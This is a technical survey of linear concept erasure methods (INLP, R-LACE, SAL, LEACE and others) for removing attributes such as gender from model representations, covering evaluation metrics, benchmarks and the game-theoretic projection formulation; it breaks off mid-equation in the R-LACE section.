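# Minimax, Spectral and Rate-Distortion Methods for Linear Concept Erasure

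## What linear concept erasure does and how it is judged

Concept erasure edits the vectors that a trained machine-learning model computes so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute, called a concept, from them. The concept is often a person's gender or race, but it can also be the tense of a verb or the topic of a text. Linear concept erasure tries to stop only linear classifiers, the simplest kind, and most of its methods make linear edits. Researchers mostly use it to keep text classifiers from relying on gender or race. They also use it to interpret models, by removing a property from the vectors partway through a network and checking how the output changes.

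The model stays frozen during erasure. An older approach, adversarial training, changes the model by training it against a second network that tries to guess the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, object that adversarial training is notoriously hard to get right and that it needs a main task, which pretrained word vectors do not have.

Erasure methods differ mainly in how they choose what to delete. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a series of classifiers and deletes the directions each one uses. R-LACE trains a classifier and a projection against each other, SAL uses a matrix decomposition to choose what to delete, and LEACE computes its edit with a closed-form formula. FaRM and KRaM replace the linear edit with a neural network trained on an objective from information theory.

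### Representations and linear readability

A model's representation of an input is the vector X, with d coordinates, that the model computes for that input. Word embeddings are the easiest case, because they assign one fixed vector to each word, learned from which words occur together in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and differences between vectors reflect relationships between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in its title, using 300-coordinate vectors trained on Google News. Larger language models such as BERT compute a vector for a whole passage.

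Each input has two labels. Z is the concept to erase, and Y is the main-task label, which one still wants to predict. In a system that sorts short biographies by profession, Y is the profession and Z might be the gender of the person described.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Z is linearly readable if some linear classifier, called a probe, can be trained on the vectors to predict Z better than label frequencies alone would allow. The restriction to linear probes is practical because a typical neural classifier is a long encoder followed by a single linear layer that makes the decision, and that layer can use only what a linear classifier could read.

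### Deleting a direction

Suppose a probe on points in a plane has learned the weights (1, 1), so it scores each point by the sum of its coordinates. It labels points with a positive sum male and points with a negative sum female. The boundary is the diagonal line where the sum is zero. Moving every point onto that line at right angles sends (3, 1) to (1, −1) and (−2, 0) to (−1, 1). Every score is then zero, so the probe is useless, but each point keeps its position along the diagonal.

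This slide is an orthogonal projection. For a weight vector w it multiplies each representation by the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}.$$

The matrix $P = I - W^\top W$ deletes k directions when the rows of W are k unit vectors at right angles to each other. P moves every point to the nearest point in the nullspace of W, which is the set of vectors that W sends to zero. The rank of P, meaning its number of linearly independent columns, is d − k, and k is called the removed rank. Deleting one direction from 300-coordinate vectors leaves them with 300 coordinates, but across the data set they vary in only 299 independent ways.

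A linear eraser cannot avoid this loss of rank, because a full-rank linear map has an inverse, and a new probe could build that inverse into its weights and predict the concept as well as before. Erasers can still differ in which direction they remove and whether they adjust other directions to compensate. LEACE compensates with an oblique projection, which deletes a subspace but may shift the remaining directions.

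### The direction in which two classes differ

One direction has a special claim to deletion. The cross-covariance of X and Z is the matrix whose entries are the covariances between each coordinate of X and each coordinate of the label. For a concept with two classes, coded Z = 0 and Z = 1, it is a single column with d entries. Let p be the share of inputs with Z = 1, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average representations of the two classes. Then

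$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z) = E[XZ] - E[X]\,E[Z] = p\mu_1 - p\big(p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0\big) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The cross-covariance therefore points from one class mean to the other, and it is zero exactly when the two means are equal. When the classes are the same size, it is a quarter of the difference between the means. Since a binary concept has at most one such direction, LEACE removes at most one direction after rescaling X to even out its variance, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

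A probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the cross-covariance. Least-squares regression, for example, adjusts the cross-covariance for correlations among the coordinates of X, which changes its direction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) use this difference in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* to prove that INLP can delete more dimensions than it needs to.

### INLP, the 2020 baseline

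INLP had a predecessor: in 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took the difference vectors of ten gendered word pairs, such as "she" and "he", found their main axis by principal component analysis (PCA), and deleted that axis from words that ought to be neutral. The weakness was the reliance on hand-picked pairs. INLP learns its directions from labelled data instead:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from X. A support vector machine or logistic regression will do.
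2. Build the projection that deletes the direction of the classifier's weights, and apply it to every vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. They have no component left along the deleted direction, so the new weights lie at right angles to the old ones.
4. Repeat until no new classifier beats guessing, or for a fixed number of rounds, and return the combined projection.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the combined matrix is a projection onto the vectors that every classifier maps to zero. The drawback is that the matrix loses rank as rounds are added. For a two-class concept, each round projects out one direction, so n rounds lower the rank by up to n. The 2020 experiments used 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT representations.

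Many rounds are needed partly because deleting a probe's direction makes the class means coincide only if that direction is parallel to the line between them. Otherwise some of the difference remains for the next probe to use. The 2020 paper instead concluded that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. Much of the later work disputes this. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), for instance, replaces the 35 rounds with a single well-chosen projection.

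To use INLP inside a neural classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze the encoder, insert the projection after it, and retrain only the last linear layer on the edited vectors. They also found that a concept erased over a whole data set can still be readable within parts of it. For example, gender might be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among the nurses alone. In the classification experiments, each round therefore trains its probe on the members of one randomly chosen main-task class.

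### Measuring how thoroughly the concept is gone

Mapping every input to the same vector removes a concept such as gender perfectly, but it also removes everything else, as Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. A method therefore needs one score for how thoroughly it removes the concept and another for how much other information it destroys.

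The usual test of how thoroughly a concept has been erased is to train a new probe on the edited vectors and compare its accuracy with majority accuracy, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. That target is 50% for a concept split evenly in two and 90% for a 90/10 split, so a probe that scores 90% in the second case has learned nothing. The probe has to be new because the concept can still be predictable when the adversary used in training fails. In the R-LACE experiments, the adversaries of adversarially trained models guessed gender almost at random, but newly trained classifiers could still predict it.

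Linear guardedness, the formal goal of LEACE, means that no linear predictor does better under any convex loss than one that ignores X. This guarantee does not extend to accuracy or to AUROC, the chance that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, because neither is a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that equal class means do not make every linear score uninformative under AUROC. Suppose every member of class A scores 0, while 90% of class B score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both means are 0, yet a random member of B outranks a random member of A 90% of the time, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. A probe trained with an ordinary convex loss, such as logistic loss, would gain nothing from this score. Real data are rarely so lopsided, but a probe slightly above majority accuracy does not by itself refute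 a method's proof.

The choice of probe matters far more. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network or a support vector machine with a curved boundary, can often recover what a linear one cannot. On word vectors edited by INLP, a linear classifier scored 49.3% for gender, while a network with one hidden layer scored 85.0%. These scores don't conflict, because INLP, R-LACE and basic SAL are meant to protect only against linear classifiers. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the edited vectors only with such classifiers. The FaRM and KRaM papers routinely report results from nonlinear probes, so their figures for INLP can look much worse than those in the INLP paper.

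*Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), the FaRM paper, adds minimum description length, a measure taken from Voita and Titov. This measure uses the probe to compress the labels and counts the bits needed to communicate them to someone who already has the vectors. It can distinguish two probes that reach the same final accuracy when one needs far more examples. Good erasure leaves a long description for Z and a short one for Y.

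Some measures do not use a probe. The V-measure, for example, is computed by splitting the vectors into two clusters and checking how closely they match the gender groups. For word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how close male and female first names are to words for concepts such as career and family. WEAT measures stereotyped association, so a method can do well on it while gender remains easy to predict.

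### Measuring what else was lost

Where there is a main task, the obvious measure of damage is how accurately a classifier still predicts Y. The result depends on whether the experimenters retrained that classifier after the edit. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), the SAL paper, found that a classifier trained on the original vectors often performs poorly on edited ones, under both INLP and SAL, so most published figures come from a retrained last layer. Main-task accuracy also covers only the information that the task uses. If Y and Z are correlated in the data, some of the drop in accuracy comes from removing Z itself, as when gender helps predict profession.

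The rank of the representations after the edit can be measured without a downstream task. FaRM's evaluation treats a higher rank as a sign that more information survives. For projections, the drop in rank is a fair count of the dimensions removed, though it counts a direction the model depends on the same as one full of noise. Rank is much less informative for nonlinear methods, because random vectors also have full rank but preserve no information.

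SimLex-999, WordSim353 and Mturk771 are existing tests for word vectors, each a list of word pairs with human ratings of similarity or relatedness. The score is the correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarity of the two word vectors. A change in this score is hard to interpret. INLP raised it in the original experiments, which is an improvement if the score measures quality. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* instead uses the scores to measure stability, so staying close to the original is better and INLP's increase counts against it. The paper also measures stability by counting changes among the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

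Mean squared change, $E\|X' - X\|^2$, is the average squared distance between the edited vector X′ and the original. It is the quantity that LEACE minimises, and it has a natural floor. *LEACE* (2023) includes a formula for the nearest edit that brings the cross-covariance to zero when the label of every input is known:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z - E[Z]),$$

where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the cross-covariance and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the variance of Z. With two classes this amounts to sliding each class as a block until both means sit on the overall mean, at an average cost of $p(1-p)\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2$. Any method that equalises the class means must change the vectors at least this much. The measure suits small linear edits. It is of little use for FaRM and KRaM, whose networks rescale their outputs to a common length and have no reason to keep the original axes.

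KRaM's authors proposed a measure that still works in that case. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours among the original vectors and again among the edited ones, and compute the share that appear in both lists. Averaged over the data, this is the alignment score:

$$A_k(f) = \frac{1}{k}\,E\big[\,|\mathrm{knn}(x) \cap \mathrm{knn}(f(x))|\,\big].$$

Random vectors have an average alignment score of k/n, where n is the number of inputs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set k to half of n, so the useful range runs from 0.5 to 1, and 0.75 is only halfway between random noise and untouched data. They chose that k in a synthetic test that deleted the dominant directions of 100-dimensional data and compared alignment with the accuracy of predicting the original labels. The correlation was about 0.99. This is good evidence that the score works for linear deletions, but weaker evidence for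 nonlinear edits, which can rearrange neighbours while keeping much of the information, as the KRaM paper acknowledges. The score did detect one failure that a probe would have missed. A competing method left gender easy to predict, which suggested that it had preserved the data, but it had scrambled the neighbours within each gender.

### Why the TPR gap is a different thing

Many erasure papers also report a TPR gap. The true positive rate (TPR) of a classifier for a class y is the share of real members of y that it recognises, and the gap is the difference in that share between two groups:

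$$\mathrm{GAP}_{z,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=z, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=z', Y=y).$$

If a classifier recognises 90% of the female nurses in a data set and 60% of the male ones, its gap for nurses is 0.3. To summarise the gaps across many professions, researchers take their root mean square, which gives extra weight to the largest. Some also report the correlation between each profession's gap and its percentage of women.

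The TPR gap measures the fairness of decisions, while probe accuracy measures what the vectors contain, and neither determines the other. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap because it fails both groups equally, so an edit that ruins the representation can look fair. When Shao and colleagues gave INLP few concept labels, the gaps were small but the sentiment classifier was close to random, so they could not tell whether INLP had removed the bias or only corrupted the vectors. Conversely, erasing gender from the data as a whole can leave gender differences within a single profession. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude from their R-LACE experiments that the link between predicting gender and the TPR gap is "not clear cut".

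The FaRM and KRaM papers also report demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier assigns each label to each group, regardless of the true label. A perfect classifier has no TPR gap, but it violates demographic parity if most nurses in the data are women. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions on the same data.

### Three recurring data sets

The GloVe benchmark consists of word vectors for the 150,000 most common words in a pretrained embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 most male-leaning and the 7,500 most female-leaning words by their position along the line from "she" to "he", added 7,500 neutral words, and held out 30% of the words for testing. The benchmark has no main task, so damage has to be measured by changes in word similarity, neighbours or rank. The labels come from a linear function of the vectors, which guarantees that a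 linear probe starts near 100% accuracy. This makes the benchmark a clean but rather artificial test of linear erasure, since "gender" here means a position along one line.

**Biographies.** In 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues collected short biographies from the web, each with the person's profession (one of 28) and gender (recorded as male or female). The INLP paper used 393,423 of them, 65% for training; the SAL paper reports 115,000. Each biography is usually represented by either a sum of FastText word vectors or BERT's final-layer vector for the text. Always guessing the most common label gives an accuracy of about 53.5% for gender and 30% for profession. Gender and profession are strongly correlated in this data, as they are in the labour market, so thoroughly erasing gender should somewhat reduce accuracy on profession.

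**Tweets.** The third benchmark lets experimenters choose that correlation. Its tweets come from a 2016 collection by Blodgett and colleagues, which papers call TwitterAAE or DIAL. Y is sentiment, happy or sad, inferred from the emoji in the tweet. Z is whether the author writes African American English or Standard American English, inferred from the demographics of the author's neighbourhood, so a probe on this data predicts a proxy for dialect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) would have preferred to study credit, insurance or hiring decisions but knew of no suitable public data. They used harmless tasks with no inherent link to race instead, reasoning that if race leaks into a sentiment classifier, it will probably leak into more sensitive ones too.

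The vectors come from DeepMoji, a network trained on millions of tweets to predict their emoji. Experimenters keep the two sentiments and the two dialects equally common overall and vary how strongly sentiment and dialect are correlated. At a ratio of 0.7, for example, 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones are in African American English. The ratios run from 0.5, where dialect carries no information about sentiment, to 0.8, where a classifier gains a lot by using dialect to predict sentiment.

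## The game between a predictor and a projection

INLP repeatedly trains probes and deletes their directions, but it isn't guaranteed to delete as few directions as possible. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues turn the choice of directions into a two-player optimisation problem between a linear predictor of the concept and an orthogonal projection that deletes k directions from every vector before it reaches the predictor. For some loss functions this problem has an exact solution, with which INLP can be compared.

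### The rules

Take n inputs with representations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and concept labels $z_1,\dots,z_n$. The predictor has a weight vector θ and gives input i the score $\theta^\top P x_i$, where P is the projection. A loss function ℓ measures how badly a score fits its label, and both players work on the same total:

$$L(\theta,P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(z_i,\ \theta^\top P x_i\big).$$

The predictor's weights minimise L and the projection P maximises it. P must be an orthogonal projection that removes a k-dimensional subspace. The predictor is a linear regression if the loss is squared error and a logistic regression if it is log loss.

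The main-task labels Y do not appear in L, so only the limits on P keep the edit from destroying other information. If P could be any matrix, the zero matrix would be optimal. Fixing the removed rank at a small k rules that out.

Requiring P to be an orthogonal projection closes a different loophole. If the eraser could be any matrix and the predictor's weights stayed fixed, the eraser could multiply every vector by −1000. This would make correct scores wildly wrong and the loss enormous, but a retrained predictor could recover the concept as easily as before by using weights of the opposite sign. An orthogonal projection can't flip or stretch vectors. It also leaves them in their original coordinates, and researchers can interpret the deleted subspace as the part of the space that encodes the concept.

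The literature uses the word "adversary" for both players. The R-LACE paper applies it to the projection in its conclusion, while work on adversarial training usually applies it to the network trained to recover the concept.

### Which player moves first

There are two ways to write the game:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{P} L(\theta,P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{P}\min_{\theta} L(\theta,P).$$

The player with the outer operator chooses first, and the other player responds to that choice. The first version is a minimax problem, and the second is a maximin problem.

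Suppose the predictor moves first. Whatever weights θ it commits to, the projection can delete the direction of θ itself. Then $P\theta = 0$, every score is zero, and the loss is that of a predictor that ignores its input. Deleting one direction is enough for this. So the predictor cannot guarantee itself a lower loss than $\sum_i \ell(z_i, 0)$, and it can guarantee exactly that loss by choosing θ = 0. Hence

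$$\min_{\theta}\max_{P} L(\theta,P)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,0).$$

If the predictor has an intercept, the right-hand side becomes the loss of the best constant guess. For log loss and a binary concept whose two values are equally common, this loss is log 2, or about 0.693, per input.

This formula doesn't depend on the representations, so the value is the same for vectors that record gender plainly in one coordinate as for vectors that contain no trace of it. The solution also doesn't identify which direction to remove, because every projection does equally well against θ = 0, including one that deletes a direction of pure noise.

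In the useful version, the projection commits first and the best possible predictor then responds. This matches the usual test of erasure with a new probe, and the solution is now a projection that one can apply. Moving second can only help a player, so the maximin value is never larger than the minimax value. The projection therefore cannot raise the predictor's loss above that of the constant predictor. If it reaches that value, the predictor gains nothing, under that loss, from using the vectors.

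The published papers do not consistently distinguish the two orders. The conference abstract of Ravfogel and colleagues calls the problem a "minimax game", but the abstract of the revised preprint has "maximin", and the preprint's proofs put the projection first. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper that applies the game to nonlinearly transformed vectors, writes the linear game with the predictor first and the nonlinear game with the projection first.

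The argument for the trivial value assumes a single weight vector, which is enough for a binary concept. A predictor for a concept with many classes has one weight vector per class, and a projection that deletes one direction can't cancel all of them.

### Squared loss: delete one direction

Stack the representations as the rows of an n × d matrix $\mathbf{X}$ and the labels in a column $\mathbf{z}$, and subtract the means from both. With squared loss and k = 1, the game becomes

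$$\max_{P}\min_{\theta}\ \|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{X}P\theta\|^2.$$

Write $c=\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{z}$. The solution deletes the direction of c and nothing else:

$$P^\star = I-\frac{cc^\top}{c^\top c},\qquad \theta^\star=0,$$

and the value is $\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$, the loss of always guessing the mean.

No projection can raise the predictor's minimum loss above $\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$, because the predictor can always choose θ = 0. The projection $P^\star$ achieves this bound. Under $P^\star$, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at θ = 0 is $-2P^\star\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{z} = -2P^\star c$, which is zero because $P^\star$ deletes c. Since the loss is convex in θ, θ = 0 is a global minimum.

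The same gradient shows that the optimal projection is unique when $k=1$ and $c \neq 0$. The loss reaches its ceiling only if $Pc=0$, and exactly one projection that removes a single dimension satisfies this condition. If $k \geq 2$, the projection must still remove $c$, but the other directions it removes are arbitrary because the loss is already at its ceiling. For a binary concept, a larger $k$ therefore removes more information without raising the loss further.

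On centred data, c is n times the cross-covariance of X and Z, so for a binary concept it is parallel to the difference between the class means. Centring matters because the predictor in this game has no intercept. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the data are not centred, c is the sum of the vectors in class 1, so it points towards that class's mean instead. Deleting c moves the mean of class 1 to the origin but can leave the other mean elsewhere, in which case a probe with an intercept could still tell the classes apart.

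### Rayleigh quotients: delete k eigenvectors

The second exact case covers a family of losses built from a symmetric matrix A. The Rayleigh quotient of a vector u is

$$\frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top u},$$

and it depends on the direction of u but not its length. Its smallest possible value is the smallest eigenvalue of A, which it takes when u is the corresponding eigenvector.

Several standard methods find a direction by minimising such a quotient. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the scores have the largest covariance with the label. This corresponds to $A=-cc^\top$, with a minus sign because the predictor minimises. Principal component analysis uses $A=-\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$, which does not depend on the labels.

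In the game, the predictor picks θ and its loss is the Rayleigh quotient of $P\theta$. Order the eigenvalues of A from smallest to largest, $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_d$, with eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ of length one at right angles to each other. The best projection deletes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, since they are the k directions most useful to the predictor:

$$P^\star = I-\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_jv_j^\top,\qquad \theta^\star=v_{k+1},\qquad \text{value}=\lambda_{k+1}.$$

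The sum has to stop at k, because a sum over all d eigenvectors would turn $P^\star$ into the zero matrix.

Under $P^\star$, the vector $P\theta$ must be a combination of $v_{k+1},\dots,v_d$, so the lowest quotient the predictor can reach is $\lambda_{k+1}$. To show that no other projection does better, it is enough to count dimensions. Any allowed $P$ keeps a subspace of dimension $d-k$, and the vectors $v_1,\dots,v_{k+1}$ span a subspace of dimension $k+1$. These dimensions add up to $d+1$, which is more than the dimension $d$ of the whole space, so the two subspaces share some nonzero vector $u$. Since $P$ keeps $u$, the predictor can choose $\theta = u$, and its quotient is at most $\lambda_{k+1}$ because $u$ is a combination of the first $k+1$ eigenvectors.

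The printed proof of this second half is less general because it evaluates the quotient only for projections that line up with the eigenvectors. One sentence also has the projection keep the first k eigenvectors when it should delete them. The lemma is still correct.

For PLS with one column of labels, $A=-cc^\top$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $-\|c\|^2$, with eigenvector $c$. Deleting $c$ raises the value of the game to zero, so no remaining direction covaries with the label. Squared loss and PLS therefore give the same projection for a binary concept. With several label columns, $A$ is built from the full cross-covariance, and SAL deletes the first $k$ eigenvectors of $A$.

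Changing the order of moves causes a bigger problem here than it did with squared loss. Suppose the predictor commits to θ first and the projection may delete one direction. For any unit vector u not orthogonal to θ, deleting the direction of $\theta-(u^\top\theta)u$ turns θ into a multiple of u. The projection can therefore bring the predictor's direction arbitrarily close to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the minimax value is $\lambda_d$ whatever θ was. For PLS with a handful of label columns, that value is zero, which would wrongly imply that one deletion removes all the covariance. By contrast, the maximin value stays below zero until k reaches the rank of the cross-covariance.

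### When INLP deletes more than it has to

These solutions make it possible to test whether INLP is efficient. The answer depends on which loss its probe minimises.

With a Rayleigh loss, INLP is optimal. The first probe finds $v_1$, and INLP deletes it. The other eigenvectors are orthogonal to $v_1$, so the deletion doesn't change them or their eigenvalues, and the second probe finds $v_2$. After k rounds, INLP has deleted the k eigenvectors in the optimal solution. This is a standard way to compute a singular value decomposition one component at a time.

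With squared loss, Ravfogel and colleagues show that INLP is not optimal. A least-squares probe has the weights

$$w_1=S^{-1}c,\qquad S=\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X},$$

while the direction that needs deleting is c. The two are parallel only if c is an eigenvector of S, for example when the data vary equally in all directions. Otherwise part of c survives the deletion and a second round is necessary. The factor $S^{-1}$ improves the probe's predictions but spoils the choice of what to delete.

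The excess can be as large as the whole space. Each later probe must satisfy the least-squares equations while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. Working through those equations shows that after j rounds INLP has deleted the span of

$$S^{-1}c,\ S^{-2}c,\ \dots,\ S^{-j}c.$$

The concept is fully removed only when this span contains c. If S has d distinct eigenvalues and c has some component along every eigenvector, as one would expect of real data, the span doesn't contain c until j = d. By then INLP has deleted all d dimensions, although deleting one direction would have been enough.

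In practice, researchers stop INLP much earlier, once new probes barely beat guessing. How fast the concept fades depends on how unevenly the data vary. Let κ be the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest. In the worst case, the part of c that survives the first round is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) times as long as the original. That is 80% when κ is 9, and nearly 100% when some directions have almost no variance. A large κ is normal for the vectors inside language models.

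So INLP is wasteful because of the probe it uses, not because it repeats. For a binary concept, the optimal solution is the same for either probe, but INLP reaches it in one round with a PLS probe and may need d rounds with a least-squares probe. Rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance would also let the least-squares version finish in one round, but the deleted direction would then be optimal in the rescaled coordinates, not necessarily in the original ones.

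Neither proof covers the support vector machines and logistic regressions that INLP normally uses. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues offer experimental evidence instead. In every experiment they found a single direction whose deletion neutralised the concept, while INLP needed more than one. To find that direction under log loss, they relaxed the game to a larger set of matrices, the Fantope, and trained the two players against each other rather than using a formula.

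### Adding the main task to the game

Three years earlier, Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, had solved a related game that includes the main task. It has three players. An encoder E, which may be any matrix with r rows and d columns, turns each x into a shorter vector Ex. One linear regression then predicts Y from Ex and another predicts Z, both with squared error. Let $J_Y(E)$ and $J_Z(E)$ be the lowest errors that the two regressions can reach on the encoded vectors. The problem is

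$$\min_E\ J_Y(E)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_Z(E)\ge\alpha,$$

where the user sets α, the smallest error on the concept that they will tolerate. The encoder commits first and the regressions respond to it, so the order of moves is the useful one. The encoder must also have r smaller than d, since the concept regression could undo an invertible one.

The geometry is easiest to see when the coordinates of X are uncorrelated and all have variance one. In that case

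$$J_Z(E)=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{ZZ})-\|P_E\,\Sigma_{XZ}\|_F^2,$$

where $P_E$ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the rows of E, and the double bars with subscript F denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The regression's error is the total variance of the concept minus whatever part of the cross-covariance falls inside the subspace that E keeps. The constraint limits the length of that shadow. If Z is a single number, this means that the kept subspace must stay outside a cone around $\Sigma_{XZ}$, or at most touch it. A higher α widens the cone. Among the subspaces that qualify, the best one makes the smallest angle with $\Sigma_{XY}$, the cross-covariance of X with the main-task label.

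Although the problem is neither convex nor differentiable, Sadeghi and colleagues derive its global optimum in closed form, which also gives the best r. They extend the method to nonlinear encoders by first mapping the data through a kernel, a function that computes inner products in a larger space. On image and tabular data, they report a trade-off between the two errors comparable to that of deep networks trained adversarially.

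Ravfogel and colleagues describe this unconstrained encoder as more expressive than an orthogonal projection but less interpretable. However, a linear predictor on Ex can compute exactly those weighted sums of the original coordinates whose weights lie in the row space of E, and an orthogonal projection onto that row space makes the same sums available. The encoder can change the length and coordinates of the vectors, but it can't hide more from a freely trained regression than the projection does while keeping the same information about Y.

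Complete erasure does not require knowing Y either. Setting α to the full variance of Z forces every kept direction to be orthogonal to $\Sigma_{XZ}$. The largest subspace with that property is the orthogonal complement of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which contains every other permitted subspace. Keeping all of it therefore gives the lowest possible error on Y. Projecting onto it solves the squared-loss game without any main-task labels.

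Complete erasure still makes Y harder to predict when Y and Z are related. In the equal-variance case with one-dimensional labels, let φ be the angle between $\Sigma_{XY}$ and $\Sigma_{XZ}$. The regression for Y loses a share $\cos^2\varphi$ of the variance it explained before erasure, which is a quarter at 60 degrees and three quarters at 30 degrees. No linear encoder can avoid this loss. Sadeghi and colleagues' formulation offers more than the R-LACE game only when the user accepts partial erasure. Lowering α then recovers some accuracy on Y in exchange for a measured amount of leakage, whereas in the projection game the user can adjust only the whole number k.

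### Breaking perfect separation

A third formulation, from computational geometry, replaces the loss with a yes-or-no test of whether a flat boundary can separate two classes, with all the points of each strictly on its own side. In *Obstructing Classification via Projection*, Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) start with points that each carry m binary properties, such as gender and whether the person is a nurse, and that can be separated in this way for every property. They ask whether deleting one direction can destroy this separation for the first property while preserving it for the others.

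Their criterion uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Two classes are strictly separable exactly when their hulls don't touch. Deleting a direction therefore destroys strict separation if and only if some line in that direction passes through both hulls, because the deletion collapses the line to a point that both projected hulls share.

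Whether the other properties can survive depends on which combinations of labels occur in the data. If the points include all $2^m$ combinations, are in general position (with no accidental alignments), and d is at least m, a suitable direction always exists. The proof constructs it:

1. Fix a separating boundary for each of the other m − 1 properties. Deleting any direction parallel to all of these boundaries leaves every point on its original side, so the other properties stay separable.
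2. Measure each point only by its position relative to those boundaries, which gives it m − 1 coordinates whose signs are its other labels. Every combination of labels occurs, so both classes of the first property have points in every combination of signs. Each class's hull must then contain the origin, and the two hulls overlap.
3. By Kirchberger's theorem, a classical result on separating points, m + 1 of the points are enough to produce an overlap.
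4. Choose a direction parallel to all the boundaries whose deletion makes those m + 1 points fall into the same arrangement as in step 2. Their hulls then overlap in the projected data too.

If even one combination is missing, the guarantee fails. For every m above 1, Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct data sets in which any single deletion that keeps the other properties perfectly separable also keeps the first one perfectly separable. In a data set without male nurses, for instance, there may be no single deletion that breaks the perfect separation of gender while keeping nurses perfectly separable from everyone else.

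Ravfogel and colleagues cite this work as a proof of optimality against support vector machines (SVMs). This is right for hard-margin SVMs, which require perfect separation, but that requirement makes the test very easy for an eraser to pass. Deleting the direction that joins one vector from each class makes the two vectors coincide, so strict separation becomes impossible even if a probe still classifies every other input correctly. Deleting the difference between the class means also passes the test, since each mean lies inside its class's convex hull. So does the first round of INLP with a hard-margin SVM, because the SVM's weights point along the line between the nearest points of the two hulls. INLP experiments still ran for dozens of rounds because they aimed to make the probe no better than guessing. The SVMs that researchers use in practice also tolerate some errors, so they can still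 predict the concept when perfect separation is impossible.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also consider the more demanding goal of maximising a measure of how far the projected classes are from being separable. They can compute the best projection efficiently under certain conditions, but the problem may be hard in general. They also study classifiers with more complicated boundaries, for which deleting one direction is no longer enough. The number of deletions needed then depends on the Helly number, which is roughly the number of points needed to show that two classes are inseparable.

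## R-LACE: the relaxed game and how it is solved

The exact solutions to the projection game cover squared loss and Rayleigh quotients, but most probes for a concept such as gender are classifiers, which usually minimise log loss. Ravfogel and colleagues give no formula for that case. Their method, R-LACE, trains the predictor and the eraser in turn by small gradient steps. During training the eraser only has to belong to a larger set of matrices called the Fantope, and the method rounds it to a projection at the end.

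### Why log loss gave no formula

With squared loss, the predictor's best weights solve a system of linear equations. One can write them down for any given projection and then look for the projection that leaves the highest loss. Logistic regression first turns a score s into a probability, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the best weights have to satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\sigma(\theta^\top P x_i)-z_i\big)\,P x_i=0.$$

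θ appears inside σ in these equations, and no general formula solves them for θ. The weights must be computed numerically for each projection, so there is no explicit expression for the lowest loss to maximise over P.

Ravfogel and colleagues also note that the game always has a solution if the weights are bounded, but that finding it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. That result covers a broad family of constrained games, and individual games in it can still be easy. The log-loss game for a binary concept turned out to be one of these, because deleting the difference between the class means solves it for any convex loss. The 2022 paper does not include this result, and Ravfogel and colleagues search for a solution numerically.

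### From projections to the Fantope

The set of projections that remove k directions is non-convex, meaning that it can contain two points without containing the points between them. For vectors with two coordinates and k = 1, one projection deletes the horizontal coordinate and another deletes the vertical one. Their average halves both coordinates and deletes neither, so it isn't a projection. A gradient step moves in a straight line, so it leaves this set immediately.

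R-LACE replaces the set with its convex hull. Let M be the matrix being trained. The Fantope is

$$\mathcal{F}_k=\{M \text{ symmetric}:\ \text{every eigenvalue of } M \text{ is between 0 and 1, and } \mathrm{Tr}(M)=k\}.$$

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. With two coordinates and k = 1, every such matrix has the form

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12+a & b\\ b & \tfrac12-a\end{pmatrix},$$

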